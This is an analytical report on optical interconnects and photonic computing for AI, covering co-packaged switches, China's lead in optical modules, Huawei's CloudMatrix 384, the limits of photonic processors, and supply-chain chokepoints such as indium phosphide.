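In January 2026 Patel and colleagues described shipments of co-packaged switches as very low and expected cloud companies to adopt them slowly. A failed plug-in module is easy to replace, but a fault inside a co-packaged switch can disable many links at once. Buyers can also bargain with many competing module makers, but few companies make switches.

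Nvidia has moved fairly quickly since then. The cloud company Lambda began using Nvidia's Quantum-X switches with Blackwell racks in June, according to Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics*. The Ethernet version is now in full production, and Nvidia lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as first adopters. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* treats the production line as a sign of maturity, since co-packaged optics had long been hard to make in volume. Nvidia has not said how many switches it has sold, so the line is better evidence that the manufacturing works than that demand is large.

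Broadcom has been working on co-packaged switches for longer. Meta tested 15 of Broadcom's earlier switches and found that their co-packaged links ran for an average of 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for plug-in modules. Broadcom (2025) announced that its newest co-packaged switch, which carries 102.4 Tbit/s, was "now shipping", but in the same announcement described it as sampling with early customers. Broadcom (2026) reported in March 2026 that the Tomahawk 6 family was in volume production. That family includes switches for plug-in modules, so the report doesn't establish how many co-packaged switches Broadcom makes.

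Both companies rely on TSMC to make their optical parts. Lightmatter planned to release its first commercial products in 2026 and has not published shipment figures.

All these switches connect racks to each other. Patel and colleagues think optics will matter more for the much heavier traffic that now runs between accelerators over copper. They expect Amazon to adopt optical links for this traffic with its Trainium 4 accelerator, and Nvidia with Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

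### Who makes the modules

Plug-in modules are still the main business, and Chinese companies lead it. A cluster of about 18,000 Blackwell accelerators needs some 46,000 modules for its main network alone. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that China's Innolight took 27 percent of data-centre module revenue in 2025 and the American company Coherent took 17 percent. Eoptolink, also Chinese, came third. Chinese makers had about 60 percent of revenue and two-thirds of units. Innolight also ships the most 800 Gbit/s modules, though Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly 25B in 2025* (2026) reports that Eoptolink, Coherent and Nvidia are catching up.

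China gained this position largely because foreign competitors withdrew. The research firm LightCounting found that most Japanese and American suppliers had left the business by 2020, according to Lightwave's *LightCounting reports leadership shakeups in optical transceiver market* (2023).

In August 2026 press reports said the US government was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese modules. Counterpoint Research warned that Western makers couldn't replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's output within one to two years, and that a shortage would idle accelerators that cost far more than the modules. A ban could also have harmed American companies with factories abroad. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) notes that the Federal Communications Commission's recent bans cover everything made abroad in a category, whoever owns the factory.

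The commission left optical modules out of the equipment rules it completed in September (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). American dependence on the modules probably contributed to that decision, though the government could still ban them separately. The Chinese manufacturers Innolight and Eoptolink also depend on the United States. More than 90 percent of their revenue from the fastest modules comes from abroad, mostly from American cloud companies, and they build the modules with American signal processors and mainly American and Japanese lasers.

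### Can fast links make up for slow chips?

CSIS's *Controlling Light* argues that optical links can sometimes compensate for older chips. If accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data, a system with older chips and optical links could outperform one with newer chips and copper links.

The possible gain from better links depends on how much time chips spend waiting for data. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on a fast system, 40 for arithmetic and 60 for moving data. Links that moved data instantly would cut that to 40 seconds. On the same number of chips a third as fast, the arithmetic alone would take 120 seconds, so even instant links would leave the job slower than on the fast system. To catch up, the owner of the slower chips has to spread the work over more of them, which good links make possible.

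An early example is Hummingbird, an accelerator introduced in 2023 by Lightelligence, an American company with Chinese funding. It used light to connect electronic circuits that TSMC made on a 28 nm process, which Chinese foundries can also run. Lightelligence said Hummingbird beat competitors on delay and efficiency in certain AI tasks, but did not publish the comparative figures. Hummingbird shows that the design can be built, but the company's claim is weak evidence that it can rival advanced chips.

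### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced in 2025, is a much better test. It joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the network. Each of the 48 servers contains eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Each of these chips connects to 16 switch chips in the switch racks, which have 48 ports each, one for every server. No part of this network has less capacity than the connections inside a server. Accelerators in different servers therefore exchange data almost as fast as those in the same server, with less than 3 percent lower bandwidth and under a microsecond of extra delay.

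The system needs 6,912 plug-in modules, or 18 per accelerator, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025). They compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell rack with 72 accelerators. The whole CloudMatrix does 300 million billion 16-bit operations a second. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives 180 million billion for Nvidia's rack. The table shows CloudMatrix's figures as multiples of Nvidia's.

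| | Whole system | Per accelerator | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Electricity use | 4.1 | 0.8 | – |

Huawei's engineers tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, a model that suits it well. Each layer of R1 contains 256 "experts", or groups of weights, and sends each token to eight of them. Huawei spread the experts over 320 dies, one on each, so tokens constantly cross the network. Each accelerator generated 1,943 tokens a second, with users waiting less than 50 milliseconds for each token. DeepSeek's own H800s averaged 1,850 tokens a second each.

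That is a good result for a chip well behind Nvidia's best, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. DeepSeek's is an average over live traffic, while Huawei's comes from a controlled test. Huawei's figure also fell to 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. The H800 is a generation older than Blackwell.

Optical links can't make the accelerators more efficient. CloudMatrix uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's rack, but its optical modules use little of that electricity. At 18.8 pJ per bit, a 400 Gbit/s module uses 7.5 watts, so all 6,912 would use 52 kW of the system's roughly 560 kW. The real figure should be lower because Huawei chose modules without signal processors. Patel and colleagues think China can tolerate the inefficiency because it has plenty of electricity.

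Unreliability is another drawback of optical links. If Huawei's modules failed as often as the plug-in modules in Meta's data, one would fail every three to six days. Nvidia designed a similar system with 256 accelerators in 2022 and cancelled it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

Chips are Huawei's scarcest input. One CloudMatrix contains 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the component Huawei finds hardest to get, while Nvidia's rack contains 576. Huawei therefore uses more than five times as much of this memory for 1.7 times the computing power. Better links help it run larger models on the chips it has, but they don't change its total output, which Epoch AI estimates is still about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

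CloudMatrix's lead over a single Nvidia rack is also shrinking. A rack of 72 Rubin accelerators has more combined memory bandwidth, at 1,584 terabytes a second against about 1,200 for CloudMatrix. In response, Huawei has announced an even larger system for late 2026, which will join 8,192 of its newer Ascend 950DT accelerators with optical links. That number is equal to 3 percent of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026.

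## Processors that compute with light

A photonic processor does part of its arithmetic with light, usually the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. In 2025 two companies published results from photonic processors that could run real programs, and in 2026 two others ran language models on combined photonic and electronic hardware. None of them has shown that it can compete with Nvidia on a large model. The multiplication takes very little energy, but converting numbers into light and back takes a lot.

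### How light multiplies

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs, x, by a grid of weights, w. Each output is a weighted sum:

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

The simplest optical method represents numbers as brightness. Suppose a beam with a brightness of 0.8 passes through a modulator that lets half the light through, and a beam of 0.4 passes through one that lets a quarter through. If both land on the same detector, it measures 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. The modulators have done two multiplications and the detector has added the results. A full processor has a modulator for every weight and a detector for every output. Brightness can't be negative, so designers get negative weights by subtracting a reference reading.

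The other main method uses interference. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. If light enters through one port, it divides between two exits:

share of light at the first exit = cos²(delay ÷ 2)

The delay is expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees equal to one wavelength. With no delay, all the light leaves through the first exit. At 180 degrees it all leaves through the second, and at 60 degrees 75 percent leaves through the first. If light enters through both input ports, each exit carries a weighted sum of the two waves, and because the waves can cancel, the weights can be negative. A mesh of interferometers mixes every input with every other.

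A mesh that loses no light can only redistribute it, which rules out most matrices. Designers get the rest by placing a column of attenuators, which dim the light, between two meshes. A mesh for N inputs has N(N − 1)/2 interferometers, according to *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026), so the whole circuit needs

2 × N(N − 1)/2 + N = N²

adjustable devices, one for each weight.

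Researchers at MIT built the circuit from which much of the field grew. *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (Shen, Harris and colleagues, 2016; published in *Nature Photonics* in 2017) describes a chip with 56 interferometers that multiplied 4 × 4 matrices. The researchers trained a small network on an ordinary computer to tell four spoken vowels apart, then set the chip's delays to match. The chip identified 138 of 180 test sounds, or 76.7 percent, while a simulation of the same network identified 165. Noise in the detectors and small errors in the delays caused most of the difference. The chip did only the multiplications. Between layers, detectors measured the light, a computer applied the network's nonlinear step, and the results went back in as new light.

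Shen and colleagues predicted that such circuits would be at least 1,000 times as energy-efficient as graphics chips, and perhaps tens of millions of times as efficient for large networks. Shen later founded Lightelligence, and Harris founded Lightmatter.

### Why a bigger matrix saves energy

The prediction rests on how energy use grows with the size of the matrix. An electronic chip spends energy on each multiplication, so doubling the width of a square matrix quadruples the energy needed. In a photonic circuit, the light passes through the whole matrix at once, and energy goes mainly to converting digital numbers into signals that drive the modulators and converting the detectors' readings back into digital form.

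An N × N matrix requires N² multiplications but only N conversions on the way in and N on the way out. With N = 64, that is 4,096 multiplications for 128 conversions, or 32 per conversion. If a conversion takes 1 pJ, a round number for illustration, the conversions use about 0.03 pJ per multiplication. The 4 × 4 matrices at MIT allow only two multiplications per conversion, so the conversions would use 0.5 pJ per multiplication.

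This calculation assumes that the weights are already in place. Loading them takes another N² conversions, which the processor can spread over all the input lists, or vectors, that it multiplies before the weights change. If it processes K vectors with each set of weights,

conversions per multiplication = 2/N + 1/K

With N = 64 and K = 1, each multiplication takes slightly more than one conversion, so using light saves nothing. At K = 32, loading the weights takes as many conversions as the data does. Loading becomes a small share of the total only when K reaches the hundreds. A study discussed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, for the kind of network used in language models, optical hardware saves energy mainly with large models and large batches.

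Photonic processors are therefore better suited to reading long prompts, where K can be in the thousands, than to writing answers, where K is only the number of users served together.

### What the simple argument leaves out

Converters are the largest practical obstacle. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Heidelberg with nine inputs and three outputs, made on a silicon photonics process at the Belgian research centre imec. The team projects that it would use 2.5 watts, mostly in converters and amplifiers, to perform 27 billion multiply-and-add steps a second. That is 0.022 trillion operations a second (TOPS) per watt. Nvidia's H200 is rated at about 2.8 TOPS per watt, or twice that in a mode that skips half the multiplications.

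For this reason, Meyer and colleagues expect efficiency to improve with size. Their 12 inputs and outputs use about 0.2 watts each, and at that rate a square core would need about 590 inputs and 590 outputs to match the H200's efficiency. Better converters would reduce that number. Running the converters faster would help less, because they become less efficient at high speeds.

Larger circuits also lose more light. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) describes a mesh in which light passes through up to N + 1 splitters. If each splitter transmits 98 percent of the light, 27 percent survives the longest path when N = 64 and 0.6 percent when N = 256. The designer then has to use a stronger laser or accept more noise.

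Noise limits precision. In a single pass, the Heidelberg chip's results were off by 19.4 percent on average. Averaging four passes reduced the error to 10.9 percent, and further averaging brought it down to about 3 percent, where inaccurate weights kept it from falling further. Averaging slows the computation. Brighter light can also reduce the error, but when the random arrival of photons is the main source of noise, the relative error falls only with the square root of the number of photons. Each additional bit of precision therefore takes four times as much light, and going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as much.

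Neural networks tolerate some error. The Heidelberg chip classified handwritten digits with 91 percent accuracy, or 98 percent when it averaged four passes. On CIFAR-10, a harder test with small colour photographs, it reached 72 percent. Computing only the last layer digitally raised that by 6 percentage points.

Photonic parts are also far larger than transistors. Each of Lightmatter's 128 × 128 cores measures 14 by 25 mm, including its analogue circuits (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). Each core holds 16,384 weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would need 4.3 million cores, covering about 1,500 square metres.

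A photonic processor has to keep fetching weights from ordinary memory. The Heidelberg chip takes 62 milliseconds to load its 27 weights, long enough to process 62 million vectors at a billion a second. Slow control electronics cause most of that delay, so engineers can shorten it greatly. But they can't avoid fetching the weights, which limits how quickly a language model can generate text, however fast the arithmetic is.

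Most photonic processors also leave the optical domain for the nonlinear steps between layers, which they perform electronically. Without these steps, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. Parto, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *High-speed reservoir computing using photonic integrated circuit optical parametric oscillators* that photonic circuits had not yet combined fast linear and nonlinear steps entirely in light. Their chip, from Caltech, is an attempt to do so. It is designed for reservoir computing, in which only the output layer is trained, so it is a long way from running a language model.

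### Amdahl's law

Even a perfect photonic multiplier would speed up only part of a program. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the running time that the new hardware affects, and s is how many times faster the hardware makes that share. If matrix multiplication takes 90 percent of the time, making it 10 times faster speeds up the whole program 5.3 times, and making it 100 times faster speeds up the program 9.2 times. Even if multiplication took no time, the remaining 10 percent would take as long as before, so the program could run at most 10 times faster.

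The share used to estimate a speedup must be a share of running time. The Heidelberg chip did 99 percent of its CIFAR-10 network's operations in light, but that doesn't establish a possible hundredfold speedup, because conversions and weight loading also take time. The same limit applies to energy. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* acknowledges that even if computation used almost no energy, moving data would still limit overall efficiency.

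### Tsinghua's ACCEL and Taichi

Some of the largest claims for photonic computing are about two chips from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Both get much of their speed from optical parts that engineers can't reprogram.

*All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues, 2023) describes ACCEL, a chip that classifies images. Light from the image passes through etched glass plates that spread and mix it in a fixed pattern. It then falls on 1,024 light sensors, and an analogue circuit adds or subtracts their currents according to stored weights of +1 or −1. The largest output voltage gives the answer, so the chip needs no analogue-to-digital converters. SMIC made the electronic part on a 180 nm process, a technology from around 2000.

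ACCEL sorted photographs of horses, ambulances and wardrobes with 82 percent accuracy. It took 72 nanoseconds and 4.4 nanojoules per image, compared with 0.26 milliseconds and 18.5 millijoules for an Nvidia A100. That makes ACCEL about 3,600 times faster and 4 million times more energy-efficient. ACCEL's energy figure includes the laser, the memory for the weights and the control circuits.

The comparison is unusually complete in that respect, but the A100 received one image at a time, and graphics chips are built to process thousands together. A conventional network called LeNet matches ACCEL's accuracy with about 22 million operations per image. An A100 that takes 0.26 milliseconds to do this is running at roughly 0.01 percent of its rated 8-bit speed. At full speed it could process images about as fast as ACCEL, though it would still use thousands of times as much energy. ACCEL's efficiency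 is therefore real for this task, and it would suit a camera that has to recognise a few kinds of object immediately, because the image already arrives as light.

Chen and colleagues reach the chip's other headline figure, 74,800 TOPS per watt, by counting everything the light does in the glass plates as arithmetic. When they count only the operations that LeNet would need for the same accuracy, the figure falls to 4,950.

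Taichi followed in 2024. It combines fixed diffraction with a small programmable mesh, and it splits large problems among several chips by encoding the answer in binary. Eleven binary digits are enough to distinguish 1,623 categories. Tsinghua University's *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024) reports 91.9 percent accuracy in recognising 1,623 handwritten characters and 87.7 percent on photographs in 100 categories. Taichi also composed music and generated pictures in the style of an artist. But only about 160 of its 4,256 artificial neurons (3.8 percent) are reconfigurable, according to Chen and Shen's *Large-scale distributed diffractive-interference hybrid photonic chiplets* (2024).

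Zhang reports in *Could China's Taichi light-based chip show the way on AI?* that the researchers said Taichi was more than 1,000 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100. At its rated 8-bit speed, the H100 achieves 2.8 TOPS per watt. Taichi's 160 TOPS per watt is only 57 times that, so the larger multiple must use a less favourable figure for the H100. Taichi's figure is also "on-chip", and Tsinghua's announcement doesn't specify whether it includes lasers, converters or memory, while the H100's power rating covers both its processor and its memory.

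### Lightmatter and PACE

The MIT paper's lead authors founded two companies, which described their processors in the same issue of *Nature* in April 2025. Both processors have far more programmable photonic parts than earlier ones, and both combine a photonic chip with ordinary electronic circuits in one package.

Lightmatter's processor has four 128 × 128 cores and control chips made on a 12 nm process. The package contains about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. Heat changes how light travels through the photonic components, so a circuit has to stabilise each one.

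Lightmatter's main achievement is accuracy. Analogue circuits can handle only a narrow range of values, so the processor scales each block of numbers until its largest value fits, multiplies, and then reverses the scaling. It also amplifies the result before converting it to digital form, which preserves small differences but risks cutting off the largest values. With these methods, it ran standard networks without retraining. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, the image network ResNet-18 kept 97.8 percent of the accuracy it has on a 32-bit digital computer. The processor also played Atari games and ran BERT, a 2018 language model with at most a few hundred million weights.

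Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 TOPS with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or 0.82 TOPS per watt. Lightmatter doesn't claim to outperform Nvidia by any multiple, and Nvidia's H200 does about 3.4 times as many operations per watt. The number formats differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Lightmatter's control chips are also two or three generations older than the H200, which accounts for part of the gap. However, Nvidia's power figure includes memory, and Lightmatter doesn't say whether its 78 watts do.

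Lightelligence's processor, PACE, is designed to produce results quickly. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes a 64 × 64 matrix with more than 16,000 photonic components, which takes as little as 3 nanoseconds per cycle. The electronic control chip uses a 28 nm process. Each input beam is either on or off, representing a one or a zero. After each multiplication, the electronics compare every output with a threshold to get a new set of ones and zeros, then send those through the matrix again. This repeats until the values stop changing.

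This procedure suits Ising problems, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A little noise can help the processor escape a poor solution, so Lightelligence's engineers adjust the noise. The matrix multiplication has an average precision of 7.6 bits.

The best-known claim about PACE is that it is 500 times faster, but accounts differ on what it is faster than. Dumé compares it with the best systems based on graphics chips. Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* compares it with small photonic circuits or single components. Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, put the advantage over commercial graphics chips at two orders of magnitude.

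All these figures compare delay on one kind of problem, not energy use or total computing power. Dumé gives PACE's time as 5 nanoseconds, and 500 times that is 2.5 microseconds, roughly what a graphics chip needs just to start a job. PACE would keep that advantage in uses where a small calculation has to finish immediately. For AI, total computing power matters more. At a billion cycles a second, a 64 × 64 matrix does 8.2 trillion operations a second, about 0.4 percent of what an H100 does.

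### The results of 2026

The Heidelberg chip is the most fully documented photonic processor of 2026. It is much smaller than Lightmatter's, but it multiplies and adds entirely in light, whereas Lightmatter's adds the results electronically. It also works with PyTorch and can run networks without retraining them for a particular chip. In March 2026 *LightIN* reported a more versatile chip that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 6.2-bit precision and can also switch network traffic and encrypt data. It uses 1.9 pJ for each multiply-and-add step, or a little under 1 pJ per operation. Shen and colleagues assumed about the same figure for graphics chips in 2016, when they predicted a thousandfold improvement.

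The table compares the efficiency figures of the larger projects. The figures vary so much mainly because each project counts different operations and different parts of the system.

| Processor | TOPS per watt | What the power figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 74,800, or 4,950 counted as LeNet | Laser, weight memory and control circuits; it needs no converters |
| Taichi | 160 | The chip; lasers, converters and memory not specified |
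| Lightmatter | 0.82 | The processor and its light; memory not specified |
| Heidelberg | 0.022 | Projected total, mostly converters and amplifiers |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.8 | The whole accelerator, including memory |

ACCEL and Taichi do well because they handle narrow tasks with mostly fixed optics. The two processors that can run an arbitrary network are less efficient than the H200. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) concludes from this kind of experience that designers will probably make photonic processors larger by giving light, electronics and digital processing the work each does best. Copying an entire digital network into optics is less promising.

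Headlines about optical chips can be misleading. For example, *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which light only carries data between electronic chips.

### Language models

Two companies ran large language models on partly photonic hardware in 2026. In April, Lumai, which grew out of research at the University of Oxford, announced that its Iris Nova server could run versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 and 70 billion weights in real time. The server sends light through open space instead of through channels on a chip, which leaves room for many more multiplications at once. Lumai recommends the server for processing prompts.

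Running a 70-billion-weight model is a large step up from BERT. The server's usefulness depends on how many tokens it produces per second, for how many users, and how much of the work its electronics do. Lumai claims up to 90 percent lower energy use than "conventional architectures", according to Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026). That phrase could mean a current Nvidia system or a much older one, and the figure may not include the energy used by lasers, converters and memory. Customers can now evaluate the server. The British research agency ARIA also plans to deploy Lumai's hardware, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. That deployment could provide independent measurements.

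Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, has moved from small models to larger ones. In June it ran a recurrent network and a diffusion model, the type that generates images, on its second-generation processor, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. In November it introduced a processor that computes Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into its frequencies. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* presents it as a way to help run a large language model. Optics suits Fourier transforms because an ordinary lens performs one without using any power. But Peddie (2026), in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, reports that the demonstration paired the photonic processor with an AMD graphics chip and that Q.ANT does not plan to sell commercial systems until the second half of 2027.

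As of December 2026, no photonic processor is known to run a large language model for many users at a cost that competes with current accelerators. Lumai is the closest. The companies' own choices also suggest that photonic computing is not yet ready. Lightmatter introduced the processor it described in *Nature* as research for the future and said that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* observes that companies pursuing optical computation have found their nearest market in communication.

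Training is further away, and no photonic processor is known to have trained a large language model. Training changes the weights after every batch of data, so the processor has to reload them constantly. Training also depends on many tiny corrections to the weights, which a 3 percent error could easily hide. The MIT, ACCEL and Heidelberg chips all ran networks that had been trained on digital computers.

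Shen and colleagues proposed training a network on the photonic chip itself by changing one weight slightly, running the network again and checking whether the result improves. Their chip had 48 delays to adjust, so it would need about 49 runs for each round of corrections. A model with 70 billion weights would need 70 billion runs, while the standard method on a digital computer finds all the corrections with about as much computation as three runs.

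## Which chokepoints photonic computing would remove, keep or create

If photonic processors became good enough to replace Nvidia's accelerators, China could make them without EUV machines. But the processors would still need high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to get. They would also need lasers, which are scarce everywhere and mostly made from indium phosphide. American and Japanese companies make most of these lasers and China produces most of the indium, so photonics would give each side a new chokepoint to use against the other.

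### "Change lanes and overtake"

Chinese commentators use this phrase to mean skipping a technology in which rivals are ahead in order to win the next one. Matthew Reynolds traced how they applied it to photonics in a January 2024 piece for CSIS. In March 2023 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said that photonic chips would be more than 1,000 times better than silicon ones and that China would finish a production line that year. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, predicted that photonic chips would make electronic ones obsolete. Sintone, the Beijing company planning the line, stressed that it needed no EUV machines. Xi Jinping had already named the wider photonics industry in 2022 as one where China could break through before others, according to China Brief's *Illuminating the Future*.

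In a letter to the Commerce Department, the US House Select Committee on China (2024) warned that photonics could render the October 2022 controls "moot". But the letter's thousandfold speed figure comes from China Brief, which took it from an article on a Chinese web portal. The letter also says Sintone built its line in 2023, though Reynolds could not establish the line's status, and China Brief described a different line, launched in June 2024, as China's first.

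Reynolds was more cautious and thought optical computing was "possibly years, if not decades away". The processors could do only a few kinds of calculation, and they needed new software. He also warned the United States not to assume that a lack of advanced machines would hold China back forever.

### What China has built

The June 2024 line belongs to CHIPX, a photonics centre in Wuxi run by Shanghai Jiao Tong University. CHIPX works with thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal that is good for fast modulators because applying a voltage changes how fast light travels through it. CHIPX announced the line's completion in June 2025. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* puts the line's capacity at 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than similar European lines, but notes that it is still a research line.

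That is very little capacity for AI. If the line made processors like Lightmatter's, each with four photonic cores of 350 mm², it could fit about 33 cores, or eight processors, on a six-inch wafer and make about 96,000 processors a year. Even with no defects, they would do as much arithmetic as 3,200 H100s, or 0.4 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

In June 2026 the same university opened a photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai with Lightelligence, a company that began in the United States and is now based in Shanghai. Jiang's *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* reports that the laboratory will work on chip designs, optical parts and algorithms. Its director, Zou Weiwen, said the field still faced fundamental scientific problems and lacked mature software, according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab* (2026).

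Investors are more excited. Lightelligence raised HK$2.5 billion (about $320 million) when it listed in Hong Kong on April 28, 2026, according to Cheng (2026), in *Deal Analysis*. Its shares rose roughly 380 percent on the first day. But the company sells optical links and switches as well as processors, and it now argues that the industry's biggest problem is moving data rather than making faster chips, according to Li (2026), in *WAIC 2026*. The jump in its share price is therefore poor evidence that investors expect computing with light to replace electronic arithmetic.

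### Does the argument hold?

Photonic parts don't need EUV. Optical links often use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,310 nm, which shortens to about 370 nm inside silicon. A channel much narrower than that can't confine the light well, so designers have little use for finer printing than DUV machines offer. If the MATCH Act ended China's imports of DUV machines, the Chinese-made ones that chipmakers are testing at 28 nm should be precise enough. But the wavelength also keeps photonic parts large, which is why holding a big model's weights in them would take so much chip area.

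The electronics around the photonic parts can also use old processes. PACE has a 28 nm control chip and ACCEL a 180 nm one, and SMIC can make both. But the electronics still do part of the work and use much of the power, so advanced nodes would still matter, though less than they do now. If an American and a Chinese company paired the same photonic circuit with the best electronics each could get, the American processor would be better.

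No photonic processor has yet matched current accelerators on large language models. Chinese researchers have made bigger claims for newer chips, including Meteor-1, from a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute. All About Industries reports that it has a peak speed of 2,560 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, that is between the peak speeds of Nvidia's H200 and B200. But peak speed doesn't measure how quickly the chip can load weights or how accurate its answers are, and photonic processors are usually weak on both.

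China can't yet make the whole system either. Its companies have only about 4 percent of the market for particularly fast laser chips, and they make little high-bandwidth memory. They are doing better at assembly. Haiguang Xinzheng, a Beijing module maker, says in a press release that it has its own design kit for silicon photonics and that a Chinese partner will package its optical parts in small volumes in late 2026 (JCN Newswire, *AI硅光互連公司：海光芯正即將登陸港股*, 2026). The release is about optical links, which are much easier to build than a processor.

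To overtake the West, China would also have to develop photonic computing before anyone else. American companies already cover every step from lasers to processors, and Lumai in Britain and Q.ANT in Germany are among the few companies to have shown photonic hardware helping to run language models. MERICS nevertheless expects China to take a leading role, because its large AI industry gives new chips a market that Intel struggled to find for its own photonic products. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's best chips have a reason to try less capable alternatives, but so far they have mostly turned to Huawei.

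### The photonic supply chain

The table assumes that photonic processors take over a large part of AI's matrix multiplication.

| Part or tool | Main suppliers | Chokepoint | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Disappears for photonic parts, stays for the best electronics | Netherlands, United States |
| Lasers | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi Electric | New | United States, Japan |
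| Indium phosphide wafers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX | New | Japan, China |
| Lithium niobate | NanoLN, Soitec, NGK Insulators | Possibly new | China, in part |
| Germanium for detectors | Chinese refiners | Stays, but weak | China |
| Photonic foundries | TSMC, GlobalFoundries, Tower, imec | Moves from a few advanced fabs to many older ones | No single country |
| Data converters | Analog Devices, Texas Instruments, in-house designs | New, but partial | United States |
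| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stays | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, Intel, ASE | Stays | Taiwan, for now |
| Design tools | Synopsys, Keysight, Luceda | Stays, but weaker | United States, in part |
| Software | Each processor's maker | Moves away from Nvidia's CUDA | Whoever attracts developers first |

Memory is the most important chokepoint for China. A chip that multiplies faster also needs to receive its model weights faster, so photonics could make China more dependent on high-bandwidth memory.

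Chinese manufacturers have about 42 percent of thin-film lithium niobate capacity, but buyers have other options. MarketPublishers' *Global Lithium Niobate on Insulator (LNOI) Wafer Supply, Demand and Key Producers* also lists French, Japanese and American producers, and Germany's Fraunhofer IOF offers production on whole wafers, according to its *Lithium niobate integrated optics*. Modulators can also be made from silicon, as Nvidia's are.

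Germanium would give China even less leverage, because a detector needs so little of it. A layer half a micrometre thick over an entire 300 mm wafer weighs about 0.2 grams. A million such wafers would need 190 kg, or about two tonnes if the process wasted nine-tenths of the metal. Chipmakers could easily stockpile that much.

### Indium phosphide

Silicon can guide light but emits hardly any, so a photonic system needs lasers made from another material. Indium phosphide can both guide and emit light, as 张 explains. Manufacturers grow a crystal from very pure indium and phosphorus, slice it into wafers, add thin layers of related materials and cut the wafers into lasers. Gallium arsenide lasers are an alternative over short distances, but China dominates gallium too.

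Different countries control different steps. China produces about 70 percent of the world's indium. Sumitomo Electric and the American company AXT make almost 80 percent of the wafers and Japan's JX about 10 percent, according to Chen and Mo (2026), in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*. But AXT makes most of its wafers in China and needs Chinese permits to export them. Wang (2026), in *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers*, puts China's share of finished wafers at about 10 percent, presumably excluding AXT's factories there. Taiwanese companies do much of the layering. Two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, have most of the capacity to make optical chips from indium phosphide, according to James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*.

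In February 2025 China began requiring export licences for indium phosphide. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the rule also covers two indium compounds used to add the layers, and the technology for making indium phosphide. AXT's Chinese subsidiary got its first permits that June and still had a large backlog a year later. The price of a six-inch wafer rose by 250 percent, to $5,000.

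Buyers can afford that price. If a laser takes up half a square millimetre, a wafer holds about 35,000 of them, and the material for each costs 14 cents. The harm comes from being unable to get wafers at all, as happened with dysprosium in 2025. Coherent's chief executive joined President Trump's delegation to Beijing in May 2026 partly to complain about the licences.

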